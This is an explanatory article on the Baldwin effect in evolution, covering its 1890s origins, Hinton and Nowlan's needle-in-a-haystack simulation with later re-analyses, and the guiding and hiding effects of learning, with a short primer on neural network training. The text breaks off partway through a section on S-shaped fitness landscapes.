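# The Baldwin effect: how learned behaviour can become innate, and whether trained neural networks show the same process

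## What is the Baldwin effect, and how does it differ from inheriting what was learned?

In the Baldwin effect, learning within a lifetime changes which genes natural selection spreads, so a behaviour that ancestors had to learn may later appear in descendants without being learned. Learning does not alter the genes that a parent passes to its young. The American psychologist James Mark Baldwin described the process in *A New Factor in Evolution* (1896), and two other scientists published much the same idea that year. Most biologists accept that it could happen but still argue about how often it has.

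### An invented case

Suppose small rodents live on an island and eat seeds and berries. A new shrub with poisonous red berries spreads across the island. A few berries make a rodent ill for a day or two, and a stomach full of them kills it. No rodent is born wary of the berries, but after falling ill, some link the sickness with the berries and stop eating them. The rest don't make the link, and sooner or later they eat enough to die.

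The rodents that can learn therefore leave nearly all the offspring, and after some generations almost every rodent on the island can learn to avoid the berries. But each newborn still has to fall ill, say, three times before it keeps away for good. Each illness takes away feeding time and occasionally kills it. So far selection has spread the ability to learn, but no rodent avoids the berries from birth.

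By chance, one rodent is born with a faint dislike of the berry's smell. The dislike is too weak to keep a hungry animal off the bush, but this rodent takes smaller mouthfuls and stops eating the berries after two illnesses. It leaves slightly more young than its neighbours, and some of them inherit the dislike. In a later generation, another variant strengthens the dislike, and one illness is enough to make the animal avoid the berries. Eventually, even a young rodent raised in a cage on grain refuses the first red berry it is offered.

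The Baldwin effect has two steps. First, learners survive where non-learners die. Then, among the learners, variants that need less learning leave more offspring.

Selection would have favoured a strong inborn aversion even without learning, but learning helped in two ways. It kept the population alive until useful variants appeared, and it made the faint dislike more valuable. A non-learner with the same faint dislike eats a little less on each visit, but keeps visiting and dies. Papineau describes the general difficulty for a behaviour with several parts, each of which depends on its own gene. The behaviour brings no advantage until all the parts are in place, so selection has no reason to favour a gene for one part alone. Learning can supply the missing parts. Baldwin made this point himself when he wrote that intelligence supplements "partial co-ordinations" and makes them functional.

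The second step also requires that animals lose fitness through the time, energy and errors involved in learning a behaviour. This loss is called the cost of learning. If a rodent could learn to avoid the berries at once and without falling ill, a rodent born wary would have no advantage over it. Turney, in *Myths and Legends of the Baldwin Effect*, adds that instinct is more reliable, because learning depends on meeting the right experience and an unlucky individual may never meet it. The biologist Ernst Mayr objected in the 1960s that the theory assumes rigid behaviour to be better than flexible behaviour. The assumption holds in our island example because we made the berries always red and always poisonous. If the poisonous berries were red in some years and black in others, an inborn aversion to red ones would protect the animals only in the red years. In the black years, it would make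 them avoid good food without protecting them from the poison.

### The basic terms

An animal's genotype is its genetic makeup, in practice its DNA. Its phenotype is everything observable about it, including its behaviour, and depends on both genotype and environment. Phenotypic plasticity is the capacity of one genotype to produce different traits in different environments. Learning is one kind of plasticity; Turney's other examples are tanning in the sun and growing calluses on the palms.

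A trait is innate if it is present in an individual that has had no relevant experience. The caged rodent's refusal is innate by this definition, but that does not mean genes alone produced it. The English zoologist W. F. R. Weldon insisted in 1902 that every character of an animal depends on both inherited and environmental conditions. Radick, in *The Baldwin Effect and the Potentialities for Thoughtful Darwinism around 1900*, retells one of his cases: water fleas had shorter and shorter spines as their water became more polluted, yet their offspring grew full-length spines in pure water. The caged rodent likewise needed warmth and food to grow a brain that dislikes the smell, though it needed no experience of the berry.

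A fitness landscape represents selection by placing similar genotypes side by side and giving each a height according to how many surviving offspring it tends to leave. Selection moves a population uphill. *Information Theory, Developmental Psychology, and the Baldwin Effect* (Chastain, 2018) assigns heights to phenotypes instead and grades landscapes by difficulty. A single hill is easy to climb. A flat plain with one peak is harder, because a population has to drift until it happens on the slope. A rugged landscape with many peaks is hardest, because a population on a low peak must go down before it can reach a higher one. For rodents on the island that cannot learn, the landscape is close to a flat plain with one peak, because no dislike and a faint dislike both end in death, and only a full-strength aversion improves survival. For rodents that can learn, the ground slopes up towards the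 peak, because each increase in dislike spares them part of an illness.

Chastain also gives a compact formula for what learning does to a phenotype:

P_T = Φ(P_0, R_T)

Here P_0 is the phenotype an animal starts life with, its instincts alone. R_T is the history of rewards and punishments over a life of length T, Φ is the learning process, and P_T is the phenotype that results. An animal's survival depends on both P_T and the difficulty of reaching it. Its young, however, inherit only the genes behind P_0 and Φ, and have to learn from their own rewards and punishments. Selection can therefore change P_0 or Φ over the generations without any animal passing on its P_T.

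### Neighbouring ideas on the same island

Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, is the direct inheritance of what a parent acquired. A mother on the island who had learned to avoid red berries would bear warier young because she had learned. Turney points out that this requires a mapping from phenotype and environment back to genotype. Her body would need some way to determine which changes in DNA produce an aversion to red berries, and to make those changes in her eggs. The Baldwin effect needs no such mapping. The two processes could look identical over a few hundred generations, but an experiment could tell them apart in one. An experimenter could let one of two genetically identical sisters learn about the berries, keep the other away from them, mate both with similar males and raise the young apart from their mothers. The two litters should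 differ in wariness under Lamarckian inheritance but not, on average, under the Baldwin effect. Another test would be to start with a population that has no genetic variation. Lamarckian inheritance could still make it warier, but selection could not until mutations arose.

Genetic assimilation is the replacement, by selection, of a trait that needed learning or an environmental trigger with one that develops without it. In the berry story, it is the change from needing three illnesses to acquire the aversion to needing none. The Baldwin effect also includes the earlier change in which learners took over the island, which would count even if the aversion never became innate. Assimilation, however, also covers traits first triggered by something like heat or a chemical, with no learning involved. Writers often confuse the two, and those who separate them do not all do so in the same way. Frozen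 Evolution's *Learned behavior may accelerate the adaptive evolution due to the Baldwin effect* credits the Baldwin effect with bodily changes that make a behaviour more effective, such as stronger beaks in birds that shell snails. Other authors separate the two by the source of the genes. In their usage, the Baldwin effect depends on new variants that happen to mimic the learned behaviour, while assimilation draws on variants already in the population, which make no visible difference until the animals meet the new conditions.

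Genetic accommodation is broader still, covering any genetic adjustment of a new trait under selection, including one that makes the trait more dependent on experience. If only some shrubs were poisonous, selection might produce rodents that sample one berry from each bush and remember the result. This would be the opposite of the caged rodent's case, in which evolution reduced the need for learning.

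Canalization is how reliably development produces the same outcome. The British biologist C. H. Waddington opened *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character* by claiming that natural selection tends to make development canalized, so that more or less normal organs and tissues form despite disturbances. A canalized aversion to red berries would appear even in rodents that grew up cold or hungry, or that had somewhat different genes. The aversion could be canalized without any rodent ever having learned it.

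In niche construction, animals alter the conditions under which they and their descendants undergo selection. Suppose mothers lead their young away from the shrubs and towards a grass with hard seeds, and the young later do the same with their own litters. The custom might last for thousands of years, with every generation learning it afresh, while rodents with stronger jaws leave more young. Learning would have steered evolution here too, but the genetic change would be in the jaw, and avoidance of the berries would still be learned.

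### From 1896 to the revival

Biologists in the 1890s were divided over Lamarck's idea that acquired characters could be inherited. The German zoologist August Weismann had persuaded many of them to reject it by arguing that changes to the body cannot reach the cells that form eggs and sperm. But if learned habits could not be inherited, it was puzzling that instincts often look like habits that earlier generations had learned. In 1896 Baldwin, the English comparative psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan and the American palaeontologist Henry Fairfield Osborn each proposed how acquired habits could become hereditary without contradicting Weismann's argument. Baldwin and Morgan discovered they agreed when both spoke at the same meeting of the New York Academy of Sciences.

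Morgan watched newborn chicks peck at two sorts of caterpillar, find one nasty, and pick out only the other when he offered the mixture again. He called a change acquired in this way a "modification" and an inborn difference a "variation", and he thought that in times of rapid change variation would follow modification. In Radick's account, Morgan called the link between habit and instinct "indirect and permissive" rather than "direct and transmissive". The less plastic races die out, while the plastic ones survive long enough for inborn variations to appear in the same direction as the modifications.

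Baldwin's example was grasping with the thumb. He imagined creatures that held things with thumb and fingers on the same side, until some of them discovered under pressure how to set the thumb against the fingers. If this was so useful that all the young without it died, every animal in the next generation would be able to learn or imitate it, and the species could then wait "indefinitely" for the instinct. This is a weakness in his account, because a species that can wait indefinitely is under no great pressure to evolve the instinct. Baldwin answered briefly that imitation does not do everything an instinct does, so the instinct still has selective value.

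Baldwin called the process organic selection, but the meaning of the phrase changed. Griffiths, in *Beyond the Baldwin Effect*, traces it to Baldwin's 1895 book, where it meant a process within one lifetime in which a creature makes many movements and keeps those that succeed, much as a child learns to write. In the 1896 paper it meant this sort of adaptation "considered as keeping single organisms alive" and so steering the variation of later generations. By 1897, when Baldwin published *Organic Selection* after consulting Morgan and Osborn, it meant the survival and build-up of "coincident variations", which are inborn variations in the same direction as the learned change. Griffiths thinks Baldwin redefined the phrase to strengthen his claim to have been first. Griffiths may be right, but the 1897 note is also Baldwin's clearest statement of the mechanism. Variations that do not coincide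 with the learned change tend to die out, so the average inborn starting point shifts towards that change, and further coincident variations become more likely.

Baldwin used the term "social heredity" for the way each generation picks up the habits of its elders by imitation and instruction. He counted it as a form of organic selection, since it keeps animals alive that would otherwise die, but he thought it also preserves functions that "never do become" congenital. He believed that social learning in animals mostly gives instincts time to form, whereas in humans inherited instincts break up to make room for learning. Griffiths argues that this larger theory resembles what biologists now call niche construction, and that the Baldwin effect was an addendum to it.

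The psychologist James McKeen Cattell objected at once. In his *Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin*, he wrote that if the ability to adapt is itself an inborn variation, "we are still in the status quo of chance variations and natural selection". He was right that the process adds no new force to evolution. But this doesn't refute Baldwin, who claimed that learning alters which variations natural selection preserves, not that it replaces natural selection.

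Waddington approached the problem through embryology. In 1942 he argued that once selection has canalised a developmental response to an outside stimulus, a gene should be able to replace the stimulus as the trigger fairly easily. He later tested the idea on fruit flies.

Simpson named the Baldwin effect in a 1953 essay and defined it in the way most later authors have followed, in a passage that Radick quotes in full. In this definition, individuals acquire useful modifications that are not hereditary, genetic factors that produce similar characteristics occur in the population, and selection then spreads those factors. This sequence is compatible with ordinary genetics, and Simpson granted that it was possible and had perhaps happened. He doubted that it happened often or that anyone could prove a case, though there was little evidence about its frequency in either direction when he wrote.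 He also thought the idea had lost its original purpose. It had appealed to people in the 1890s as a truce between Darwinians and Lamarckians, and genetics had since removed the Lamarckian side of the quarrel. Griffiths largely agrees with him, and adds that an effect can be real without being common enough to change evolutionary theory. Simpson did see one use for the idea, which was to draw attention to the range of characteristics that a single genotype can develop in different environments.

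His definition was narrower than Baldwin's theory. It left out social heredity and most of the psychology, and the effect came to mean the replacement of an acquired trait by an inherited one. Interest revived after *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) reported a computer simulation in which learning organisms evolved much faster than organisms that could not learn. Later work in computing often narrowed the idea again, to this faster evolution. Turney objected that this covered only half of the effect, because learning also has disadvantages, and in a stable environment these lead selection to favour inherited behaviour in its place.

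### Weights, training and context

An artificial neural network is a large mathematical function whose output depends on its input and on a set of adjustable numbers, the weights. A language model is a network that takes in text and predicts how the text continues, and the largest have many billions of weights. They start out close to random. Training sets them by gradient descent: the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, a formula called the loss L measures how wrong the predictions were, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss fastest. The training program then moves every weight a little in that direction,

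w ← w − η ∇L(w),

where w stands for all the weights, ∇L(w) is the gradient (the direction in which the loss rises most steeply) and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. It repeats this over a great many batches. A solution that the network acquires in this way is in-weights learning, and it remains available whatever the next input happens to be.

The weights normally stay fixed when people use the finished model, but it can still adapt to its prompt, the text it is given to work from. If the prompt lists five words of an invented language with their English meanings, the model can translate a short phrase made up of those words. This is in-context learning. The information is in the prompt and the network's calculations on it, so a new conversation without the word list starts from the same weights as before, much as a newborn rodent starts without its mother's experience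 of the berries. Gradient descent resembles evolution on the island less closely, because it computes each change to the weights from the network's own errors, whereas the rodents' genes varied by chance and selection kept some of the variants.

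## What did Hinton and Nowlan's simulation show?

Hinton and Nowlan showed that random guessing within a lifetime can lead a population to a combination of genes that selection alone would almost never find from the same starting point. Their runs did not show the whole combination becoming innate. Other researchers later ran the model for much longer and found that it did become innate in about one run in six. They also disputed how necessary the guessing was.

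### The model

Each individual has a neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) ways of wiring it is useful, and a network with one mistake is as useless as one with twenty. The fitness landscape is therefore flat except for a single spike, which Hinton and Nowlan compared to a needle in a haystack.

Each connection has its own gene, which comes in three forms, or alleles. A 1 sets the connection correctly from birth, a 0 sets it incorrectly, and a ? gives it a switch that the individual sets for itself.

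1. Create 1,000 individuals. At each of the 20 loci (the positions of the genes), draw a 1 with probability 0.25, a 0 with probability 0.25 and a ? with probability 0.5.
2. Give each individual up to 1,000 guesses. On every guess, set each of its ? switches right or wrong at random, with equal chances. Stop as soon as all 20 connections are right.
3. Work out each individual's fitness from the number of guesses it needed.
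4. Carry out 1,000 matings. For each one, draw two different parents with probability proportional to fitness and pick a random cut point between two loci. The single child gets the first parent's alleles up to the cut and the second parent's alleles after it. This is called crossover.
5. Replace the old generation with the children and return to step 2.

There is no mutation, and a ? passes to the child as a ?, however well the parent had set the switch.

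The fitness rule is

w = 1 + 19(1 − g/1000),

where g is the number of guesses needed. An individual born with twenty 1s needs no guesses and has a fitness of 20. If another finds the right settings on its 200th guess, its fitness is 1 + 19 × 0.8 = 16.2. An individual that never finds them has a fitness of 1.

This is a crude model of learning, because no guess builds on earlier ones. Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, regarded it as a lower limit on what a realistic learner could do. He also noted that the model leaves out an asymmetry in real networks, which can learn to ignore an existing connection but not to use a missing one. The model also assumes that an individual recognises the right wiring when it finds it.

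### From a few lucky guessers to the whole population

A typical member of the first generation has five 1s, five 0s and ten ?s. An individual with even one 0 can never find the right wiring, however long it guesses. The chance of having no 0s is 0.75^20, or about 0.0032, so only about three of the first thousand individuals could find it.

Even those three are each unlikely to find the right combination. Among alleles that are not 0, ?s outnumber 1s by two to one, so an individual without 0s has about 13 ?s on average. Thirteen ?s have more than 8,000 possible combinations, and each individual gets only 1,000 guesses. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, calculated that a random member of the first generation succeeds with probability 0.000558, and that 57% of starting populations have no successful individual. Belew expected about two successes in each starting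 population, but his formula uses ten ?s for every individual without 0s, which is too few.

For several generations little seems to change, because a successful individual's partner nearly always has some 0s and their child usually inherits at least one. In Belew's account, the successes still make 0s slightly rarer each generation, because successful parents have no 0s to pass on and mate more often than the rest. Eventually two successful individuals mate. Their child has no 0s, so it has a chance of succeeding too, and from then on successes multiply. In Harvey's runs this takeoff typically came between generations 5 and 15, and the 0s were soon gone. When he reduced the top fitness from 20 to 2, the takeoff came at perhaps generation 50 but was just as sudden.

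Belew found that this sequence still occurred after many changes to the simulation. Starting with more 0s and fewer ?s delayed the takeoff but didn't prevent it. Adding mutation at a rate of one in 100,000 made little difference, a rate of one in 1,000 slowed the search, and only a very high rate, one in five, made it fail.

Fifty generations of 1,000 individuals make 50,000 organisms, about a twentieth of the number of possible wirings. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that a learning trial can be almost as helpful to evolution as producing and testing a new organism, though the trial takes far less time and energy.

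It works because learning turns the spike into a hill. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of a genotype with no 0s and a given number of ?s. The last column below follows from his figures and shows how much fitness rises when a 1 replaces a ?.

| Number of ?s (all other alleles 1) | Guesses needed on average, without a limit | Expected fitness | Gain from replacing one ? with a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
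| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.009 | 0.9% |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.287 | 22% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.868 | 48% |
| 8 | 256 | 15.233 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 19.392 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 19.962 | 0.2% |
| 0 | 0 | 20.000 | – |

The hill is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. An individual with only ?s can in principle learn everything, but it has about a million combinations to try and will almost certainly fail. Replacing one ? with a 1 hardly improves its chances. For an individual with ten ?s, the same change halves the number of combinations, which often decides whether it succeeds. An individual with five ?s needs only 32 guesses on average, which lowers its fitness by about 0.6 of a point out of 20, so another 1 can add little.

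### Why some question marks never disappear

Near the top of the hill, individuals differ very little in fitness, so selection is weak. In a population of constant size where every child has two parents, the average individual takes part in two matings. If everyone else has one ? allele and a single individual has none, that individual will average about 2.004 matings, an advantage far smaller than the random variation in how often individuals are drawn as parents.

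In Hinton and Nowlan's graph, the 0s vanish quickly, but the ?s level off at about 45% of all alleles. They said this was because a few learning trials are almost always enough to set the last few switches, so there is very little pressure to specify them genetically. Belew repeated the simulation and found a plateau near 30%, which barely moved over 500 generations. He gave much the same explanation and calculated how small the advantage of setting the switches genetically is, but he thought the ?s were still falling slowly towards zero.

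Harvey showed that in general they cannot reach it. His explanation has two parts. The first successful individual has such an advantage that, within about ten generations, half or more of the genes in the population typically descend from it. Its ?s spread along with its 1s, even though 1s in their place would have been better. Biologists call this hitch-hiking. By the end of the takeoff, some loci have far more ?s than they started with.

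Genetic drift, the random change in how common an allele is from one generation to the next, can then leave every individual with a ? at the same locus. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 individuals have a ? at a locus where selection is negligible. The next generation will probably have between 270 and 330, and drift continues from the new number. Eventually the count reaches 0 or 1,000. The locus is then fixed, meaning that every individual has the same allele there, and it can't change again without mutation. Under drift alone, a locus with 30% ?s has a 30% chance of becoming fixed for ?.

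Harvey ran the model 20 times for 500 generations. In 19 of the runs at least one locus had become fixed on ?, and the overall share of ?s ended between 6% and 20%. He also gave a rule that drift decides the outcome when 2sN is much less than 1, where N is the population size and s is the proportional advantage of the better allele. For the last remaining ?, 2sN is 3.8, so selection should usually have prevailed. But in his runs as many as four loci became fixed on ?, and 2sN is about 15 at that point. He attributed this to hitch-hiking, which had nearly removed the 1s from those loci before drift took over.

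This does not explain the original 45%. At that level an individual has nine ?s, and by Harvey's figures replacing one of them would still raise its fitness by 31%. *How to Shift Bias* puts the average fitness in the 1987 experiment at about 11.6 after 50 generations, which matches Harvey's calculation for nine ?s and is well below 20. Hinton and Nowlan's remark about the last few switches is correct for four or five switches but cannot account for nine. Harvey could not explain the discrepancy, but suggested that the original program had a quirk or that the published graph, which was drawn by hand, was only a rough indication.

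### Does the learned wiring become innate?

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, objected that graphs of this kind show only that selection favours learning, which they called "not exactly an extraordinary result". The 0s disappear but the ?s remain, and the ?s must also disappear for the learned wiring to become innate. In their example run, one locus became fixed on ? in generation 91, after which the population's wiring could never become fully innate.

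One run can't show how often this happens, so they carried out between 100,000 and 100 million runs for each setting of the model. They followed each run until every locus was fixed on 1 or any locus was fixed on something else. With the original settings, the wiring became fully innate in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. Hinton and Nowlan had followed their simulation for about 50 generations.

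To see what learning contributed, Fontanari and Santos allowed only one guess, which amounts to no learning. The innate wiring then took over with a probability of about 9 in 100 million, so learning made this outcome nearly two million times more likely. They estimated the probability without learning by measuring how often non-learners succeeded when 1s made up more than 34% of the starting alleles, fitting a curve to the results and extending it down to 25%. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but it must be very small, because a starting population of 1,000 has only about one chance in a billion of containing an individual with twenty 1s.

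When ?s were rare at the start, and 1s and 0s each made up nearly half of the alleles, learning made the innate wiring less likely to spread through the whole population. A likely reason is that without learning, the all-1 genotype is 20 times as fit as any other, but with learning, genotypes with one or two ?s and 1s everywhere else are almost as fit. Drift can then fix a ? where selection would otherwise have fixed a 1.

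The number of guesses mattered for a similar reason. Fontanari and Santos found that the innate wiring took over most often when an individual had about 2^(0.4L) guesses, where L is the number of loci. For 20 loci that is 256, about a quarter of what Hinton and Nowlan allowed. With very few guesses hardly anyone finds the wiring, while with a great many, each guess reduces fitness so little that being born with the answer gives little advantage. An individual that needs 100 guesses loses 7.6 points of fitness if its limit is 250 but only 1.9 if its limit is 1,000.

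Hinton and Nowlan expected a more sophisticated learning procedure only to strengthen their argument. It should help a population find the wiring, because more genotypes could learn it. But if better learning also reduces the fitness lost to learning, these results suggest that the wiring would become innate less often. In a further experiment, individuals inherited the limit on guesses, with starting values from 1 to 2,000. The runs that ended with the innate wiring mostly ended with high limits. A high limit gives an individual more fitness for the same number of guesses, so selection favours it even though a lower limit would make the wiring more likely to become innate.

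### Could the population have managed without learning?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that an evolutionary search without learning never solved the problem. They explained that the right genotype is very unlikely to appear, and that if it does, mating will probably break it up, so on average it leaves fewer than one descendant with the same genotype.

The British biologist John Maynard Smith accepted this in his commentary *When learning guides evolution* (1987). He imagined a sexual population of 1,000 non-learners in which 1s and 0s are equally common. He estimated that the right genotype would appear about once in 1,000 generations and that its offspring would lose it, so the population would in effect never evolve the right settings. He thought that a large asexual population would soon evolve them, because its members pass on their genotypes whole.

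Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that the point about mating is wrong for the population Maynard Smith described. Suppose an all-1 individual mates with a random partner, half of whose alleles are 1s. The child has twenty 1s with probability 1/2 if the cut gives it one allele from the partner, 1/4 if it gives two, and so on. Averaged over the 19 possible cuts, the probability is almost exactly 1/19. But the all-1 individual has 20 times the fitness of everyone else, so it mates about 40 times and leaves about two all-1 children. Those children do the same, and the genotype spreads exponentially.

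They then ran the simulation without learning. With 1,000 individuals and equal numbers of 1s and 0s, the right genotype took over in 14 of 100 runs within 150 generations. In a larger set of runs, the probability of takeover was 0.172 and the average time was 174 generations. With 100,000 individuals, the average time fell to 28 generations, about as fast as the learners in the 1987 experiment found the solution.

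These results differ from the 2017 figure of 9 in 100 million because the two papers, both co-written by Santos and Fontanari, start with different populations. In the 2014 paper, 50% of the non-learners' starting alleles are 1s. The 2017 paper takes the 1987 population and removes learning, which leaves 25% 1s and makes every ? as useless as a 0. The proportion of 1s also affects the descendants of a good genotype. If only a quarter of a partner's alleles are 1s, the calculation above gives about 0.7 all-1 children instead of two, and Hinton and Nowlan's statement about descendants holds.

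The fairer comparison depends on what the ?s replaced. If each ? replaced an allele that was equally likely to be a 1 or a 0, the learners should be compared with a non-learning population that has 50% 1s. On that comparison, learning did not make the innate wiring more likely (the probabilities are 0.167 and 0.172), and the wiring took over ten times as long to become fixed with learning. The learners did benefit from the right wiring long before it was innate, because within a few dozen generations most of them could find it by guessing. If the right alleles are instead scarce at the start, learning makes a very large difference.

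Santos and colleagues also questioned the apparent efficiency of learning. A thousand individuals with up to 1,000 guesses each can test a million wirings in a generation, which is about as many as there are. A non-learning population of roughly 100,000 did as well, so they reckoned that one new genotype is worth about ten guesses. That makes a guess much less valuable than Hinton and Nowlan had estimated, since they thought it could be almost as helpful as a new organism. Guessing would still be more efficient wherever ten guesses take fewer resources than one organism.

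The 1987 settings also favoured the learners. An individual with the average of ten ?s had 1,024 combinations to try and was allowed 1,000 guesses. Santos and colleagues calculated that with 30 connections and the same limit, even an arbitrarily large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations. With 16 connections, 2,500 individuals and a limit of 250 guesses, they saw little reason to say that learners evolved much faster than non-learners.

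Other results suggest that learners cope better than non-learners as the number of loci grows. Under the formulas the two papers fitted to their simulations, a population needs about 15% more individuals for each added locus to keep the same chance of success if they can learn, and about 44% more if they can't. The comparison is rough because the 15% figure applies only while success is fairly rare, and the two figures come from different starting populations.

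Part of the support for the original claim came from a mathematical mistake. In 1990 Fontanari and R. Meir published a calculation that others often cited as evidence for the benefits of learning. For an infinite asexual population of non-learners starting with 25% 1s, their formula gives about 520 million generations before the 1s take over. Santos and colleagues, including Fontanari, found that the formula assumes genes are reshuffled every generation, whereas an asexual individual passes on all its genes together. The corrected answer is 15 generations. However, this measures only how quickly selection spreads the right genotype, because an infinite population contains it from the start. In a finite population, the difficulty is finding that genotype in the first place.

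### Are there needles in nature?

All these calculations assume that a behaviour with 19 of its 20 parts in place has no benefit. Fontanari and Santos think that such all-or-nothing structures are unlikely to exist in nature. They hold the standard view that complex organs evolved from simpler ones that were already useful, perhaps for something else. If each improvement is useful, selection can favour it without help from learning.

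Hinton and Nowlan had conceded most of this in 1987. They called their example extreme and unrealistic, and wrote that the Baldwin effect works only in spaces that would be hard to search without an adaptive process such as learning. They said the effect is "of little interest" to biologists who believe that natural landscapes already have gentle hills. Although they accepted that evolution's success is a good reason to think its landscapes are gentle, they argued that it does not show what those landscapes would be like without learning and flexible development, because the animals that biologists observe already have both.

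The dispute is therefore more about how often a behaviour is useless until it is nearly complete than about the simulation, which provides no evidence on that question. Santos and colleagues said their own work showed that a population could solve this particular problem without the Baldwin effect, but did not show that the effect is unlikely in nature.

### Cooperation in place of learning

Cooperation, like learning, can make an incomplete set of genes useful. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, removed the ?s from the model and let individuals pool their genes. His population had 1,024 members, each with 20 genes that were either 1 or 0. The program sorted them at random into groups of four, and a group succeeded if at least one member had a 1 for each of the 20 genes. The program broke up the groups that failed and sorted their members again, up to 20 times in a generation.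 Members of groups that succeeded early were the most likely to become parents, regardless of their own genes.

Houghton started with 30% 1s, so that about one of the first 256 groups would succeed. The average number of 1s per individual rose rapidly from 6 to 16, then slowly towards 20. Without cooperation, the population never found the solution. The rise slowed at 16 for the same reason that the ?s persisted. Four individuals with sixteen 1s each cover all 20 properties 97% of the time, so there is little selection for more 1s. When Houghton gave an advantage within successful groups to any member that had all twenty 1s itself, the average rose quickly to 20.

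Houghton described the model as "simple to the point of caricature" and meant it to show that cooperation could guide evolution, with or without learning. Cooperation would help only where animals with different parts of a skill can combine them, as they might in hunting. It would not help in growing an eye, because, as Houghton pointed out, neither learning nor cooperation can supply the rest of an eye to an animal with five per cent of one, the usual example of a useless part.

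## When does learning speed up evolution, and when does it slow it down?

Learning speeds up genetic change when individuals with better genes gain proportionally more from it than individuals with worse genes, and slows it when those with worse genes gain more. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, learning sped up evolution because only individuals already close to the right wiring had much chance of guessing the rest. On smoother fitness landscapes, learning often slows genetic change because it lets individuals with worse genes catch up.

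### Guiding and hiding

Learning could either speed up or slow down evolution in the island's rodents. A faint inborn dislike of the deadly berries mainly helps the animals that can learn, so learning strengthens selection for an inborn aversion (the guiding effect).

Now suppose the berries cause only a mild stomach ache, and a rodent with the faint dislike eats half as many as its neighbours. If rodents couldn't learn, the dislike would halve the number of stomach aches it gets in its lifetime. But if every rodent learns to avoid the berries after one bite, the dislike saves it one bite at most. In this case, called the hiding effect, learning makes the two kinds of rodent almost equally fit, so selection barely favours the dislike.

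Mayley described the same two steps as the berry story in *No Pain, No Gain* (1996). Selection first spreads the ability to learn, then reduces the fitness lost to learning. Mayley introduced the term "hiding effect" in *Guiding or Hiding* (1997).

Mayley also pointed out that learning can guide evolution to the innate version of a behaviour only if similar behaviours tend to come from similar genotypes, a property he called neighbourhood correlation. Learning searches among behaviours, while evolution searches among genotypes, and two similar behaviours may depend on very different genes. An animal might then need to learn only a little to reach the best behaviour, even though hundreds of mutations would be needed to make that behaviour innate.

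### The fitness-ratio criterion

Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff (2006), in *On the Influence of Lifetime Learning on Selection Pressure*, turned the distinction into a calculation. Let a single number x describe an individual's genotype, and let f(x) be its fitness. Selection changes the population's mean genotype in one generation by

Δx̄ = Cov(x, f) / f̄,

where f̄ is the mean fitness and Cov(x, f) is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with higher x tend to be fitter. If the population covers only a short stretch of the landscape, that stretch is nearly a straight line with slope f′. The covariance is then Vf′, where V is the genetic variance in x, and

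Δx̄ ≈ V f′/f = V (ln f)′.

The response to selection therefore depends on the slope of the logarithm of fitness. One extra offspring makes a bigger difference when the average individual has two than when it has twenty.

Let f_L(x) be the fitness of the same genotype when it can learn. Learning changes the response by

V (ln f_L)′ − V (ln f)′ = V g′/g, where g(x) = f_L(x)/f(x).

V and g are both positive, so only the sign of g′ matters. Learning speeds up evolution if the ratio of fitness with learning to fitness without it rises towards the optimum, slows evolution down if the ratio falls, and makes no difference if the ratio is constant.

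*The Influence of Learning on Evolution* (Paenke, Kawecki and Sendhoff, 2009) proves the result without the straight-line approximation. The proof covers any finite population, provided that fitness and the ratio each only rise or only fall across the range of genotypes present. It starts with two individuals and shows that the result still holds each time another is added.

Suppose two individuals have fitnesses of 1 and 2 without learning, so the fitter one leaves two thirds of the offspring. If learning doubles both fitnesses, that share stays the same. If learning adds 2 to both, they become 3 and 4 and the share falls to 57%, so an equal benefit for everyone slows evolution. If learning subtracts 0.5 from both, the share rises to 75%, so an equal loss speeds evolution up.

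### A smooth hill and a flat plain

On a smooth hill where log fitness is −x²/2, and x is now the distance to the optimum, the slope is −x. If learning halves every individual's distance, log fitness becomes −(x/2)²/2 = −x²/8, and the slope becomes −x/4. Selection is a quarter as strong, so the population needs about four times as many generations to cover the same distance. With a genetic variance of 0.01, the population takes about 69 generations to evolve halfway to the optimum without learning and 277 with it.

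The fitness ratio leads to the same conclusion. It is e^(3x²/8), which is about 4.5 at a distance of 2 from the optimum, 1.5 at a distance of 1, and exactly 1 at the optimum. Learning raises fitness everywhere except at the optimum, but it slows evolution because it helps the individuals furthest from the optimum most.

Papaj's (1994) insect model is a similar published case. The insects must adapt to a single kind of host plant, and each starts life with an inherited response between 0 and 1, where 1 is ideal. Learning closes the remaining gap quickly at first and then more slowly, and fitness depends on the average response over a lifetime. Paenke and colleagues proved that the ratio in this model falls as the inherited response approaches the optimum, at every speed of learning. With one of the settings they plotted, raising the inherited response from 0.25 to 0.5 increases fitness by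 71% in insects that cannot learn, but by less than 1% in those that can.

The flat plain with one peak is different. Suppose fitness is 20 on the peak and 1 everywhere else. Let an individual's chance of learning the peak behaviour be one half if its genotype is one step from the peak, and let that chance halve with each further step.

| Steps from the peak | Fitness without learning | Fitness with learning | Ratio |
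|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

With learning, each step towards the peak raises fitness by between 50% and 90%. The ratio of fitness with learning to fitness without it rises until one step from the peak, then drops to 1 at the peak, because an individual born with the behaviour has nothing left to learn. So learning weakens selection for the final step even here. That step would multiply fitness by 20 without learning, but doesn't quite double it with learning. If learners one step away almost always succeeded, the final step would barely raise fitness, which is what happened with the last question marks in the 1987 model.

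### The same hill can do both

Many real landscapes probably lie between these two. Paenke and colleagues used an S-shaped landscape, where fitness rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. They simulated 100 asexual individuals that started near the bottom.

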